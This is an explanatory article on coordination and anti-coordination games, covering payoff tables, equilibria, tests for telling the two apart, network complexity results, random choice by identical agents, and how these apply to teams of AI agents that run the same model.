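# Coordination and anti-coordination games: when a group does best if its members act differently

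## What coordination and anti-coordination games are

In a coordination game, agents do best by choosing the same action. Driving is the standard example, since it hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right as long as everyone picks the same side. In an anti-coordination game, agents do best by choosing different actions. For example, two people looking for a lost dog cover more ground if they take separate paths. Both terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

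In game theory, a game consists of some agents (people, animals, firms, programs), a set of actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent. The agents need not be rivals. The sum of their payoffs is the joint welfare, which is usually what matters to whoever runs the whole team. In the simplest games, the agents choose once, at the same time, without talking.

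### Two small games

In the splitting game, two agents each take one of two jobs, A or B. Each job has room for only one agent, so if both take the same job, they earn nothing. If they take different jobs, the one on A earns 3 and the one on B earns 1. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Splitting game | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
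| Agent 1 takes B | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the matching game, each job needs two agents. Agents on the same job earn 2 each, and agents on different jobs earn nothing.

| Matching game | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 takes B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best joint welfare is 4 in both games, so any difference in how well a team does comes from what the agents have to do to reach 4.

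To predict play, game theorists look for each agent's best response, the action that gives it the highest payoff given what the other agent does. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Coordination games and conflicts of interest* describes a pencil-and-paper method for finding best responses. In the splitting game, if agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gets 0 from A and 1 from B, so its best response is B, and a dot goes in the lower left cell. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets 3 from A and 0 from B, so a dot goes in the upper right cell. Circles mark agent 2's best responses, which are B when agent 1 plays A (upper right) and A when agent 1 plays B (lower left).

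In a cell with both a dot and a circle, each agent's choice is a best response to the other's. Such a cell is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both games have two Nash equilibria. In the splitting game, they are the cells where the agents take different jobs, and in the matching game, they are the cells where the agents take the same job.

An equilibrium can be unfair. The agent on B earns 1 while its partner earns 3, and it stays on B only because moving to A would leave it with nothing. An equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than another equilibrium. CORE Econ describes two farmers, Anil and Bala, who flood the market if they grow the same crop. They earn 6 each if both grow the crop that suits their own land, but only 4 each if both grow the crop that suits the other's land. The second outcome is also an equilibrium, since neither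 farmer gains by switching alone. If Bala's father happened to grow the wrong crop and Bala kept growing it, the two farmers could stay in the worse equilibrium indefinitely.

So far each agent has picked one action for certain, which is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy picks each action with a fixed probability, and both games have one more equilibrium in which the agents use mixed strategies. In the matching game, each agent tosses a fair coin and expects to earn 1. In the splitting game, each agent takes A with probability 3/4. Against such a partner, A earns 3 a quarter of the time and B earns 1 three quarters of the time. Both actions earn 3/4 on average, so neither agent can gain by changing strategy. But both expect less than the 1 that the worse-off agent earns when one takes A and the other takes B.

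### One instruction for everyone

If both agents are told to take A, together they earn 4 in the matching game, the most possible, but 0 in the splitting game, the least possible. Telling both to take B does no better. This is the central difference between the two kinds of game, and it isn't limited to games with two jobs.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which two players each choose one of *n* actions. In the coordination game, both earn 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. In the "coordinated divergence game", both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. On paper, differing looks easier because there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to differ and *n* ways to match. With five actions, that means 20 equilibria against 5. An agent that chooses uniformly at random guarantees itself an expected payoff of 1/*n*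 when it has to match and (*n* − 1)/*n* when it has to differ, which is 1/5 against 4/5 with five actions.

For games played by programs, Ballestero and colleagues define the agreement rate as the probability that two programs, choosing independently, pick the same action. The expected payoff is this rate in the coordination game and one minus this rate in the divergence game. A deterministic program always produces the same output for a given input, so if two users run the same one on the same input, the agreement rate is 1. Both users then get the highest possible payoff in the coordination game and the lowest in the divergence game.

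In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis called the difference between doing the same thing and doing different things "spurious", because it depends on how one describes the actions. His example is a telephone call that cuts out. The two speakers must do different things if their options are described as "call back" and "wait", but the same thing if the options are described as "call back only if you made the original call" and "call back only if you did not".

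The trick also works on the two jobs if we call job A agent 1's own job and job B agent 2's, and let the options be "take your own job" and "take the other agent's job".

| Splitting game, redescribed | Agent 2 takes its own job | Agent 2 takes the other's job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes its own job | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 takes the other's job | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The equilibria now sit where the agents do "the same", and one shared instruction, "take your own job", earns the full 4.

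Lewis is right about the tables, but the redescription works only if each agent can tell which agent it is. For agents that can't, matching and splitting are still different problems. People on the telephone know who made the call. Two copies of a program with identical inputs and no number have no way to tell which copy is which, and if the program is deterministic, both will choose the same job when instructed to "take your own job". Ballestero and colleagues make a similar point about people asked to choose opposite sides of a coin, who cannot plan the split unless they can use their names or some other asymmetry between them.

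### The standard games

A few small games appear often in this literature, usually under nicknames. The payoffs below are typical, with the pure equilibria in bold.

| Game | Actions (X / Y) | Both X | Agent 1 X, agent 2 Y | Agent 1 Y, agent 2 X | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | left / right | **1, 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Stag hunt | stag / hare | **4, 4** | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |
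| Battle of the sexes | option A / option B | **10, 7** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **7, 10** |
| Chicken | dare / yield | 0, 0 | **7, 2** | **2, 7** | 6, 6 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure coordination game. The drivers all want to be on the same side and don't care which side it is. Their only difficulty is that either side would work, so they might choose different ones.

The stag hunt adds risk. In the story, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, and then the stag escapes. The payoffs in the table come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which used the game to test language models. Hunting the stag together is better for both players, but a hunter whose partner deserts gets nothing. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is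 the better choice only if the partner will join with a probability above 2/3. An agent that thinks the probability is lower does better to hunt the hare, even though it would prefer that both hunt the stag.

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. CORE Econ has a less dated version, in which two programmers, Astrid and Bettina, share a project. If both write in Java, Astrid earns $4,000 and Bettina earns $3,000. If both write in C++, Astrid earns $3,000 and Bettina earns $6,000. Astrid therefore prefers Java and Bettina prefers C++, but both earn less if they use different languages. Their combined earnings are higher with C++, so they might agree to use it and split the money. The redescribed splitting game above has the same structure, with 3 and 1 in place of 10 and 7.

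Chicken is the best-known anti-coordination game. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each would like to go straight over (dare) while the other gives way (yields), and if neither yields they crash. Each driver does best to yield if the other dares and to dare if the other yields. With the payoffs in the table, the drivers' total is highest when both yield (12, against 9 when one dares), but that outcome is not an equilibrium, since either driver could then get 7 instead of 6 by daring. Acting differently is therefore each driver's best response but does not maximize their total, whereas in the splitting game it is each agent's best response and also maximizes the team's total.

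Biologists call the same game hawk-dove. Two animals contest something of value *V*. A hawk fights for it and a dove backs down. A hawk that meets a dove takes *V* and leaves the dove with 0, while two doves get *V*/2 each on average. When two hawks fight, the winner gets *V* and the loser loses *C*, so each averages (*V* − *C*)/2. If *C* is greater than *V*, this average is negative, and each animal does best by playing the opposite of its opponent's strategy. If *C* is less than *V*, hawk is the better choice against either opponent, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where the problem is the temptation to play hawk rather than coordination.

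### Where the ideas came from

The economist Thomas Schelling brought coordination to prominence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Until then, game theory had concentrated on pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling proposed a spectrum from pure conflict to pure coordination. He also noticed that people coordinate better than the payoffs alone would suggest. When two strangers can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, they mostly say heads. Matching on tails would win the same prize, but heads stands out, and each expects the other to see that.

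Lewis applied Schelling's games to a puzzle about language. Words seem to be conventional, yet nobody could have agreed on the first words without already having some. He answered that a convention needs no agreement. It is a shared rule that people follow because each expects the others to. His examples of "coordination problems" include rowing in time, choosing a currency, the broken telephone call, and a party of campers who should each look for firewood in a different direction, so his term covers both the matching game and the splitting game. It does not cover Chicken with the payoffs above, because Lewis counted an outcome as a coordination equilibrium only if nobody would have been better off had any one player acted differently. In Chicken, the driver who yields would have been better off had the other yielded too.

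Hawk-dove originated separately in biology, where John Maynard Smith and George Price developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle contests without serious injury. In their model, more successful behaviour becomes more common over the generations, so the population moves towards an equilibrium without any animal reasoning about it.

The name "anti-coordination game" came into use among economists. *Network formation and anti-coordination games* (Bramoullé, López-Pintado and colleagues, 2004) applies it to games in which a player's best response is to act differently from their partner. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, in *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor*, prefers "complementary coordination game", since agents who take different parts may be cooperating as closely as agents who match. Her examples are a tango, which needs one leader and one follower, and a household,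 which does badly if two people plough and nobody cooks. She contrasts these with "correlative" coordination, where the agents must do the same thing, and uses both kinds to explain how inequity between social groups can arise. CORE Econ, like Lewis, applies "coordination game" to both kinds, so readers may need to check which sense an author intends.

### Why builders of AI teams meet both kinds

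Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* that the agents in one AI system often run the same underlying language model, with separate inputs and no shared memory. This is close to having every player run the same program, except that language models usually generate text with some randomness. That randomness varies their answers less than one might hope. Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models open-ended prompts, such as to name any city in the world. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

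Groups also fail to split up in practical work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 copies of its model Claude wrote a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. While there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could pick a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. The agents had a system for claiming tasks, but it could hardly help when they all saw the same task. The team made progress again after Carlini had an established compiler handle a random selection of the files, which left different agents with different bugs to find.

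The agents need not be on the same team, or even know of each other. Ballestero and colleagues model two firms that use AI to screen job applicants, where each AI can focus on either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the two AIs focus on different sources, 73% of the workers each firm hires are highly productive. If both focus on the same source, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 69%.

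A large project tends to contain both games. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under 29 hours. Agents on such a project play a coordination game because they have to use the same definitions to build on each other's work. Anthropic solved part of this problem by giving every agent a common set of definitions. The agents also play an anti-coordination game because they have to prove different pieces, and a common text can't divide the work by itself. Anthropic therefore told one lead agent to divide the work among the other 999, and the agents claimed their tasks in a shared database.

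## How to tell which kind of game a task is

When two agents each choose between two actions in a symmetric game, four payoffs are enough to classify the task. Each payoff is what an agent earns for one combination of its own action and its partner's. The game is symmetric if the same four payoffs apply to both agents.

| An agent's own payoff | Partner takes A | Partner takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | *a* | *b* |
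| Agent takes B | *c* | *d* |

The incentive test compares what an agent itself earns by matching its partner with what it earns by differing. If its partner takes A, the agent earns *a* by matching and *c* by differing. If its partner takes B, it earns *d* by matching and *b* by differing. If *c* > *a* and *b* > *d*, each agent prefers to differ whatever its partner does, so the game passes the test and is an anti-coordination game. If *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, each agent prefers to match, and the game is a coordination game. In the remaining cases (leaving ties aside), one action earns more whatever the partner does. Game theorists call that action dominant, and an agent with a dominant action doesn't need to guess what its partner will do.

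The welfare test compares the team's total payoffs. The total is 2*a* if both agents choose A, 2*d* if both choose B, and *b* + *c* if they choose different actions. A game passes if *b* + *c* is greater than both 2*a* and 2*d*, which means the team does best when its members act differently.

The splitting game, with *a* = 0, *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, passes both tests.

### When the tests disagree

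Chicken passes the incentive test but fails the welfare test. If A is "yield" and B is "dare", the payoffs are *a* = 6, *b* = 2, *c* = 7 and *d* = 0. It passes the first test because 7 > 6 and 2 > 0, and fails the second because the drivers earn 9 in total when they act differently but 12 when both yield. With a shared signal, they can reach a correlated equilibrium that earns them more than 9 in total, but still less than 12.

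An example from Bramoullé (2001), in *Complementarity and Social Networks*, illustrates the reason. Two neighbouring cities each choose between a clean power station and a dirty one. The electricity is worth 6 to each city, and the clean station costs 3 while the dirty one is free. Pollution spreads over both cities, doing 2 worth of damage to each if one city pollutes and 6 to each if both do. When both are clean, each earns 3. If one city then switches to the dirty station, it saves 3 and suffers 2 in damage, so it gains 1. Its neighbour also suffers 2, so the total falls from 6 to 5. The welfare test counts the neighbour's loss, which the incentive test leaves out.

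The prisoner's dilemma can produce a different kind of disagreement. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 7 and its partner earns 0. Defecting is dominant, since 7 > 3 and 1 > 0, so each agent prefers to defect whether or not the other does. Yet the total is 7 when exactly one defects, 6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. The team does best if its members act differently, but the one that cooperates would earn more by defecting.

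| Game | A / B | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Each agent prefers | The total is highest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | job A / job B | 2, 0, 0, 2 | to match | they match (4 against 0) |
| Stag hunt | stag / hare | 4, 0, 3, 2 | to match | both hunt the stag (8 against 4 or 3) |
| Splitting game | job A / job B | 0, 3, 1, 0 | to differ | they differ (4 against 0) |
| Chicken | yield / dare | 6, 2, 7, 0 | to differ | both yield (12 against 9 or 0) |
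| Power stations | clean / dirty | 3, 1, 4, 0 | to differ | both are clean (6 against 5 or 0) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate / defect | 3, 0, 7, 1 | to defect | one defects (7 against 6 or 2) |

The table has no row for agents who prefer to match in a team that does best by differing, because no such game exists. If *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, then *a* + *d* is greater than *b* + *c*, and the larger of 2*a* and 2*d* is at least *a* + *d*. So in a symmetric coordination game, one of the two ways of matching always gives the highest total, but the agents may settle on the other, as hunters do when both go for hares.

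Bramoullé and colleagues divide anti-coordination games into two kinds, which often makes it unnecessary to add up the payoffs. In games of "complementarity", such as the splitting game, both agents earn more when they differ than either could earn by matching, so these games always pass the welfare test. In games of "exploitation", such as Chicken, the agent with the worse role would be better off if its partner took that role too. The total payoff in these games may be higher or lower when the agents differ. If daring against a driver who yields gave a payoff of 11 instead of 7, the drivers would earn 13 in total by differing, and Chicken would pass both tests.

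Which test matters depends on the agents' goals. The incentive test predicts how agents behave when they pursue their own payoffs, and the welfare test gives the result that a designer should aim for. A designer can make the two tests agree by rewarding each agent with the team's total. The payoffs *a* and *d* then become 2*a* and 2*d*, while *b* and *c* both become *b* + *c*, so running the incentive test on the new payoffs is the same as running the welfare test on the old ones. In Chicken the new payoffs are 12, 9, 9 and 0. Yielding is now dominant, so Chicken is no longer an anti-coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the new payoffs are 6, 7, 7 and 2, which make it an anti-coordination game. Two selfish agents would both have defected, but two agents rewarded with the team's total have to work out which of them should defect.

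If the game is not symmetric, each agent needs a separate incentive test, and the welfare test compares four total payoffs. In CORE Econ's example, the programmers Astrid and Bettina both prefer to match. Their total payoff is $9,000 if both use C++, $7,000 if both use Java, $4,000 if each uses the language she is better at, and nothing if each uses the language she is worse at.

### What renaming the actions changes

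All of this assumes that the names of the actions are fixed. Lewis argued that "the same" and "different" depend on how one describes the options, and his argument applies to every anti-coordination game with two players and two actions. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023) note in *Some coordination problems are harder than others* that swapping the names of one player's actions turns any such game into a coordination game. As with the two jobs, renaming helps only if the agents can tell which of them should use the swapped names.

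Renaming the actions can also turn a coordination game into an anti-coordination game. The battle of the sexes is a coordination game when the actions are the two places the pair could spend the evening. It becomes an anti-coordination game if we instead describe each agent's choice as "insist" (go to one's own favourite) or "concede" (go to the other's), because the pair end up together only when one insists and the other concedes.

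| Battle of the sexes, redescribed | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| Agent 1 concedes | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

In these terms it is an anti-coordination game, and it passes both tests. If both agents follow the rule "go to whichever place comes first in the alphabet", they meet and earn 17 between them. If both follow the rule "go to the place you like best", they never meet. The agents share a rule in each case, but only the alphabetical rule uses names that mean the same thing to both.

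This may explain some odd results in tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, who had copies of the same language model play one-shot games without communicating. They list the battle of the sexes as a game in which both players want to match, and the copies saw a payoff table with named actions. In one illustration, two copies choose action A and earn 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each in the mixed equilibrium. But some models did about as badly in this game as in anti-coordination games. One small model, Gemma 4 e4B, averaged −0.88 on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium benchmark and −1 is the worst possible outcome. Copies would get a score like that if both insisted or if both conceded, and the average doesn't distinguish these cases. Shared action names don't help agents that choose by some other description, such as whether to insist or concede.

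Before running either test, the designer should write down the actions as the agents will distinguish them. "Take the north corridor" is a usable name if every robot has a compass. If the robots know only left and right, two that enter from opposite ends will take different corridors when both go left.

### More than two agents

In a larger group, the first test is whether an action becomes more or less attractive as more of the others choose it. Economists call actions strategic complements if they become more attractive, as with choosing a messaging app, and strategic substitutes if they become less attractive, as with choosing a fishing ground.

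Often an agent cares only about what some of the others do. Economists model this as a network in which each agent plays the same two-action game with every neighbour, must use the same action with all of them, and earns the sum of the payoffs. Each agent follows a threshold rule. With complements, it takes B once a large enough share of its neighbours take B, and with substitutes, once a large enough share take A.

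A group may be able to make every pair of neighbours match but unable to make every pair differ. If three agents are all neighbours of one another and want to match, they can all take action A, and all three pairs succeed. If they want to differ and have only two actions, at least two agents must take the same one, so at most two pairs can succeed. More intelligence or communication would not change this, but a third action would allow all three pairs to differ.

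The triangle also shows when renaming fails. To turn anti-coordination into coordination, every agent must use the opposite names from each of its neighbours. If agent 1 keeps the original names, agents 2 and 3 must both swap theirs, but they are also each other's neighbours. Renaming works only if the network is bipartite, meaning that the agents fall into two groups and every link runs between the groups, as with buyers and sellers. On such a network, everybody can differ from all of their neighbours at once. Grids, trees and a ring of four agents are bipartite, but a ring of five is not.

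The split that earns a group the most may not be stable. Bramoullé proved that when every agent in a network is a neighbour of every other, the share of agents on each action in equilibrium is almost the same as the probability of that action in the two-player mixed equilibrium. For the splitting game, that probability is 3/4 for job A. If ten agents each play it with all nine others, seven take A and three take B in equilibrium, so 21 pairs differ and the group earns 84. An even split would make 25 pairs differ and earn 100, but it would not be stable, because an agent on B would earn 5 and could earn 12 by moving to A. The splitting game passes both tests for two agents, but in a group of ten, too many agents take the better-paid job. Bramoullé found that this kind of loss grows with the gap between the two roles' pay and disappears if the roles pay the same.

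Raising the pay for an action can even reduce the number of agents who take it. Picture four central agents who are all neighbours, each with two outer agents who have no other neighbour, which makes twelve agents in all. Every outer agent has to take the opposite action from its own central agent. If A and B pay equally well, two of the central agents take A and so do four of the outer ones. If A pays more than twice as much as B, a third central agent moves to A, its two outer agents have to move to B, and the number on A falls from six to five. (The game has several equilibria, and these are the ones that Bramoullé singles out as the most likely in the long run.)

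### How hard it is to find the best split

On a large network, even a planner with full information may not be able to work out who should do what. Deligkas and colleagues compare the two kinds of game on networks where each agent chooses between two actions, A and B. For coordination games, a computer can efficiently find the choices that give the highest total payoff, even if the agents disagree about which action is better. The method adds two dummy agents, one that always takes A and one that always takes B, and gives each link a weight that reflects what the group would lose by cutting it. It then finds the set of cuts with the smallest total weight that separates the two dummies, and each real agent takes the action of the dummy on its side. Fast algorithms for this "minimum cut" problem are standard.

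In an anti-coordination game, the planner wants as many links as possible to connect agents who choose different actions. Bramoullé's *Anti-coordination and social interactions* (2007) showed that, when the two actions are equally good, finding the highest total payoff is equivalent to the "maximum cut" problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, which here is the number of agents. Finding such a method for maximum cut would also provide one for each of a vast class of other problems.

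The theorem behind this comparison implies that if every link carries the same symmetric game, perhaps with higher stakes on some links than on others, finding the highest total payoff is NP-hard exactly when the game passes the welfare test. Finding it is easy for Chicken with the payoffs above, even though Chicken is an anti-coordination game, because the total is highest when everyone yields. It is hard for the prisoner's dilemma above, which isn't an anti-coordination game, because the planner has to choose who defects.

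NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so it shouldn't worry someone with a small team. Sixteen agents with two actions have 65,536 possible assignments, which a computer can check in well under a second. Thirty agents have about a billion, which is still manageable. Many large networks are easy too. In a bipartite network, the agents form two groups with links only between them, so each group can take a different action. When the actions are equally good, there are also efficient methods for any network that can be drawn on a page without its links crossing.

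A planner can also accept an assignment that is good but not the best possible. Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013), in *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, studied agents who earn 1 for each neighbour they differ from. Suppose the agents start from any assignment and, one at a time, switch actions whenever that would increase their earnings. Each switch increases the number of linked pairs that differ by at least one, so the process stops after no more switches than there are links. Each agent then differs from at least half of its neighbours if there are two actions, and from at least four fifths if there are five.

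The guarantee for two actions can't be improved. If two neighbours in a ring of four agents choose A and the other two choose B, each agent matches one neighbour and differs from the other. None gains by switching alone, and two of the four links succeed. If A and B alternated around the ring, all four links would succeed.

The process also depends on agents moving one at a time. If two neighbours are both on A and switch at the same time, they will both end up on B. For a team of two, the best plan is obviously for one agent to take A and the other B, and the only difficulty is getting them to make different choices.

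### Tasks that mix both demands

Real tasks usually contain several decisions, and each one needs its own test. In the lecture slides *Getting together and stepping aside*, Jost gives the example of three friends going to a talent show who plan to wear T-shirts with the letters T, I and M to spell their favourite contestant's name. Each gets 2 if all three wear their letters. A friend who wears a new top she likes instead gets 1 whatever the others do, and one who wears her letter when someone else drops out gets 0. Deciding whether to join in is a stag hunt, so the friends want to match. Deciding who wears which letter is an anti-coordination problem, because they need three different letters. The plan already assigns the letters, so the payoff table covers only the decision about joining in.

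*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a more systematic method for tasks made up of several jobs. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on each job into a score for that job, and an outer rule combines the scores into a reward for the team. The gain from differing is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way. The table gives this gain for four agents and four jobs, with one unit of effort per agent.

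| A job's score | The team's reward | Gain if agents can divide their effort | Gain if each agent must pick one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single effort | Lowest job score | 0.75 | 1 |
| Highest single effort | Average job score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average effort | Lowest job score | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lowest single effort | Highest job score | 0 | 0 |

The top row describes a search in which one agent is enough to find each object and the team needs all of the objects. The bottom row describes a task in which everyone must turn up at the same place. In the row for average effort, the result can depend heavily on whether agents can divide their effort between jobs. Four identical agents do as well as any others if each can spend a quarter of its time on each of four jobs, but they leave three jobs undone if each has to commit to one.

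In general, a team does better when its members act differently if each job rewards concentrated effort and the team needs every job done. Amir and colleagues prove versions of this for broad families of rules and also tested it by training simulated agents. In a game where agents had to move to goals, teams whose members could learn different behaviour did better only under the rules in the top two rows.

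A single decision can also require agents both to match and to differ. Suppose four robots have to lift two crates, and each crate needs two robots. The first robot to reach a crate achieves nothing alone, the second makes the lift possible, and a third adds nothing. The choice of crate is therefore a strategic complement up to the second robot and a substitute after that. It helps to split such a decision into levels. Here, the robots in each pair have to choose the same crate, and the two pairs have to choose different crates. A designer can find where complements turn into substitutes by working out what one more agent adds at every possible headcount.

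Finally, the agents may not all want the same thing. A pursuer wants to be where its target is, while the target wants to be somewhere else. Kun and colleagues model such cases with one-way links, where an agent cares about a neighbour that may not care about it. These groups may have no stable arrangement. If agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1, and there are only two actions, someone always has a reason to switch. Deciding whether such a network has a stable arrangement is NP-hard, but for a small team one can list whom each agent wants to match or avoid and try every combination of actions.

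## What identical agents achieve by chance, in one try and in many

Two identical agents that can't communicate may still split up by luck. If each tosses a coin to choose between the two jobs in the splitting game, they end up on different jobs half the time. Roles, signals and training all take effort to set up, so a designer needs to know how well the team would do without them.

Play is symmetric when all agents follow the same rule on the same inputs and make any random choices independently. A team's independent-choice benchmark is the best expected total it can reach with symmetric play.

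### Two agents and one try

Suppose both agents in the splitting game take A with the same probability *p*. They take different jobs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), since either one may be on A. The team earns 4 if they split and nothing if they clash, so the expected total is 8*p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 2, so the benchmark is half of what two agents with assigned jobs would earn.

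Agents that pursue their own payoffs do worse than the benchmark. Against a partner that tosses a fair coin, an agent earns 1.5 on average by taking A and 0.5 by taking B, so each agent prefers A. In the mixed equilibrium, each takes A with probability 3/4, so they choose differently only 3/8 of the time and their combined payoff averages 1.5.

Raising the pay for job A barely increases what the agents expect to earn in the mixed equilibrium. If A pays *h* and B pays *l*, each agent takes A with probability *h*/(*h* + *l*) and expects *hl*/(*h* + *l*), which is always less than *l*. If A pays 9 instead of 3 while B still pays 1, each agent takes A nine times out of ten, and their expected total rises only from 1.5 to 1.8. They would expect a total of 5 if each chose by flipping a fair coin, and would earn 10 if they were certain to take different jobs.

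The table gives the expected totals for both of the original games.

| How the agents choose | Splitting game | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 0 | 4 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 2 | 2 |
| Each takes A with probability 3/4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One takes A and the other takes B | 4 | 0 |

In the splitting game, identical agents need chance to earn anything at all. In the matching game, chance only costs them.

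### More agents and more jobs

Now suppose *n* agents each choose one of *k* slots at random, with every slot equally likely. The second agent avoids the first with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*, the third avoids both with probability (*k* − 2)/*k*, and so on. Multiplying these together gives the probability that all the agents differ:

*k*! / ((*k* − *n*)! × *k*ⁿ)

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when identical agents choose independently, no shared set of probabilities does better than choosing every slot with equal probability. With two agents, the chance that both pick a given slot is the square of that slot's probability, and the sum of these squares is smallest when the probabilities are equal. For two slots, the chance of a clash is 1/2 with equal probabilities and 5/8 with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

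For a larger team of *n* agents, the chance that everyone picks a different slot is *n*! times a sum. The sum has one term for each set of *n* slots, and that term is the product of those slots' probabilities. By Maclaurin's inequality, this sum, too, is largest when all slots are equally likely.

A team may also earn something for each slot it fills, even if some agents clash. A given slot stays empty only if every agent picks a different slot, which happens with probability (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ. The expected share of slots filled is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the expected share of servers that receive any work when *n* requests are sent at random to *k* servers.

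| Agents and slots | Probability that all agents differ | Expected share of slots filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.24% | 66% |

Eight identical agents that each pick one of eight jobs at random almost never cover all eight, but on average they cover more than five. As the team and the number of jobs grow together, the probability that all agents choose differently falls towards zero, while the share of jobs covered levels off at about 63%. How much a team loses by having identical agents therefore depends heavily on whether it needs every job done or earns something for each one. A team searching eight rooms for lost property might accept random choices, but a team assembling a machine from eight different parts can't rely on them.

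Spare slots help less than one might expect. Eight agents choosing at random among 64 slots still clash more than a third of the time, and they need about 270 slots for a 90% chance of no clash. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps in a task. Yuan and colleagues consider two agents that have to collect eight targets in four steps, so they must choose different targets every time. Their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 with eight targets left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. The chance that all four steps succeed is therefore at most 0.27. This limit applies to any agents that choose independently using the same probabilities. With language models, a better model, a better shared prompt or a different temperature (the setting that controls how random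 a model's output is) cannot raise it.

Agents with different probabilities can beat the limit, but they may still clash. If one agent takes A 90% of the time and its partner takes B 90% of the time, they clash 18% of the time. Yuan and colleagues proved that two agents are certain to differ only if there is no slot that both might choose. To be certain of matching, both must always choose the same slot. If a task requires agents to match in some decisions and differ in others, they have to change how they choose from one decision to the next.

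### Agents that know they think alike

Identical agents might do better by taking their similarity into account. Hofstadter (1985) explored this idea in *Metamagical Themas* and called it superrationality. Superrational thinkers assume that everyone in the group will reason equally well and so reach the same answer. Each of them therefore asks which answer would be best if everyone gave it.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends, who each chose whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen. Each would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that only these two outcomes were possible for ideal reasoners, so they should cooperate. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

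Mainstream game theory has not adopted superrationality, because it evaluates each player's options with the other players' choices held fixed. Several of Hofstadter's friends reasoned the same way. This objection is weaker when the players are copies of one program, since a deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same question.

But knowing this helps only if the agents want to give the same answer. Hofstadter illustrates the difficulty with two concerts on the same evening. You prefer concert A but would love a report on concert B. Your friend Jane would be the ideal person to provide it because her taste in music is identical to yours, but that also means she will go to concert A.

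Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a larger version of this problem. A trillionaire writes to twenty people, who can't find out who the others are. If exactly one of them replies, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins anything. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none do, so neither choice can be the answer that superrational people want everyone to give.

They can do better by all using the same random rule. Suppose each of *N* people replies with probability *p*. Any one of them could be the only one to reply, so the chance of exactly one reply is *Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹. This chance is highest when *p* = 1/*N*. With twenty people, each should roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it lands on 1. Someone then wins 38% of the time, which gives each person a chance of just under 2%. In very large groups, the chance that someone wins falls to about 37%, or 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718).

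Many people object that those who roll the wrong number have no reason to stay silent, since they can't win without replying. Hofstadter answers that people who ignore the die never really decided to follow it. Anyone who doubts their own willpower can imagine a button that rolls the die and acts on the result automatically.

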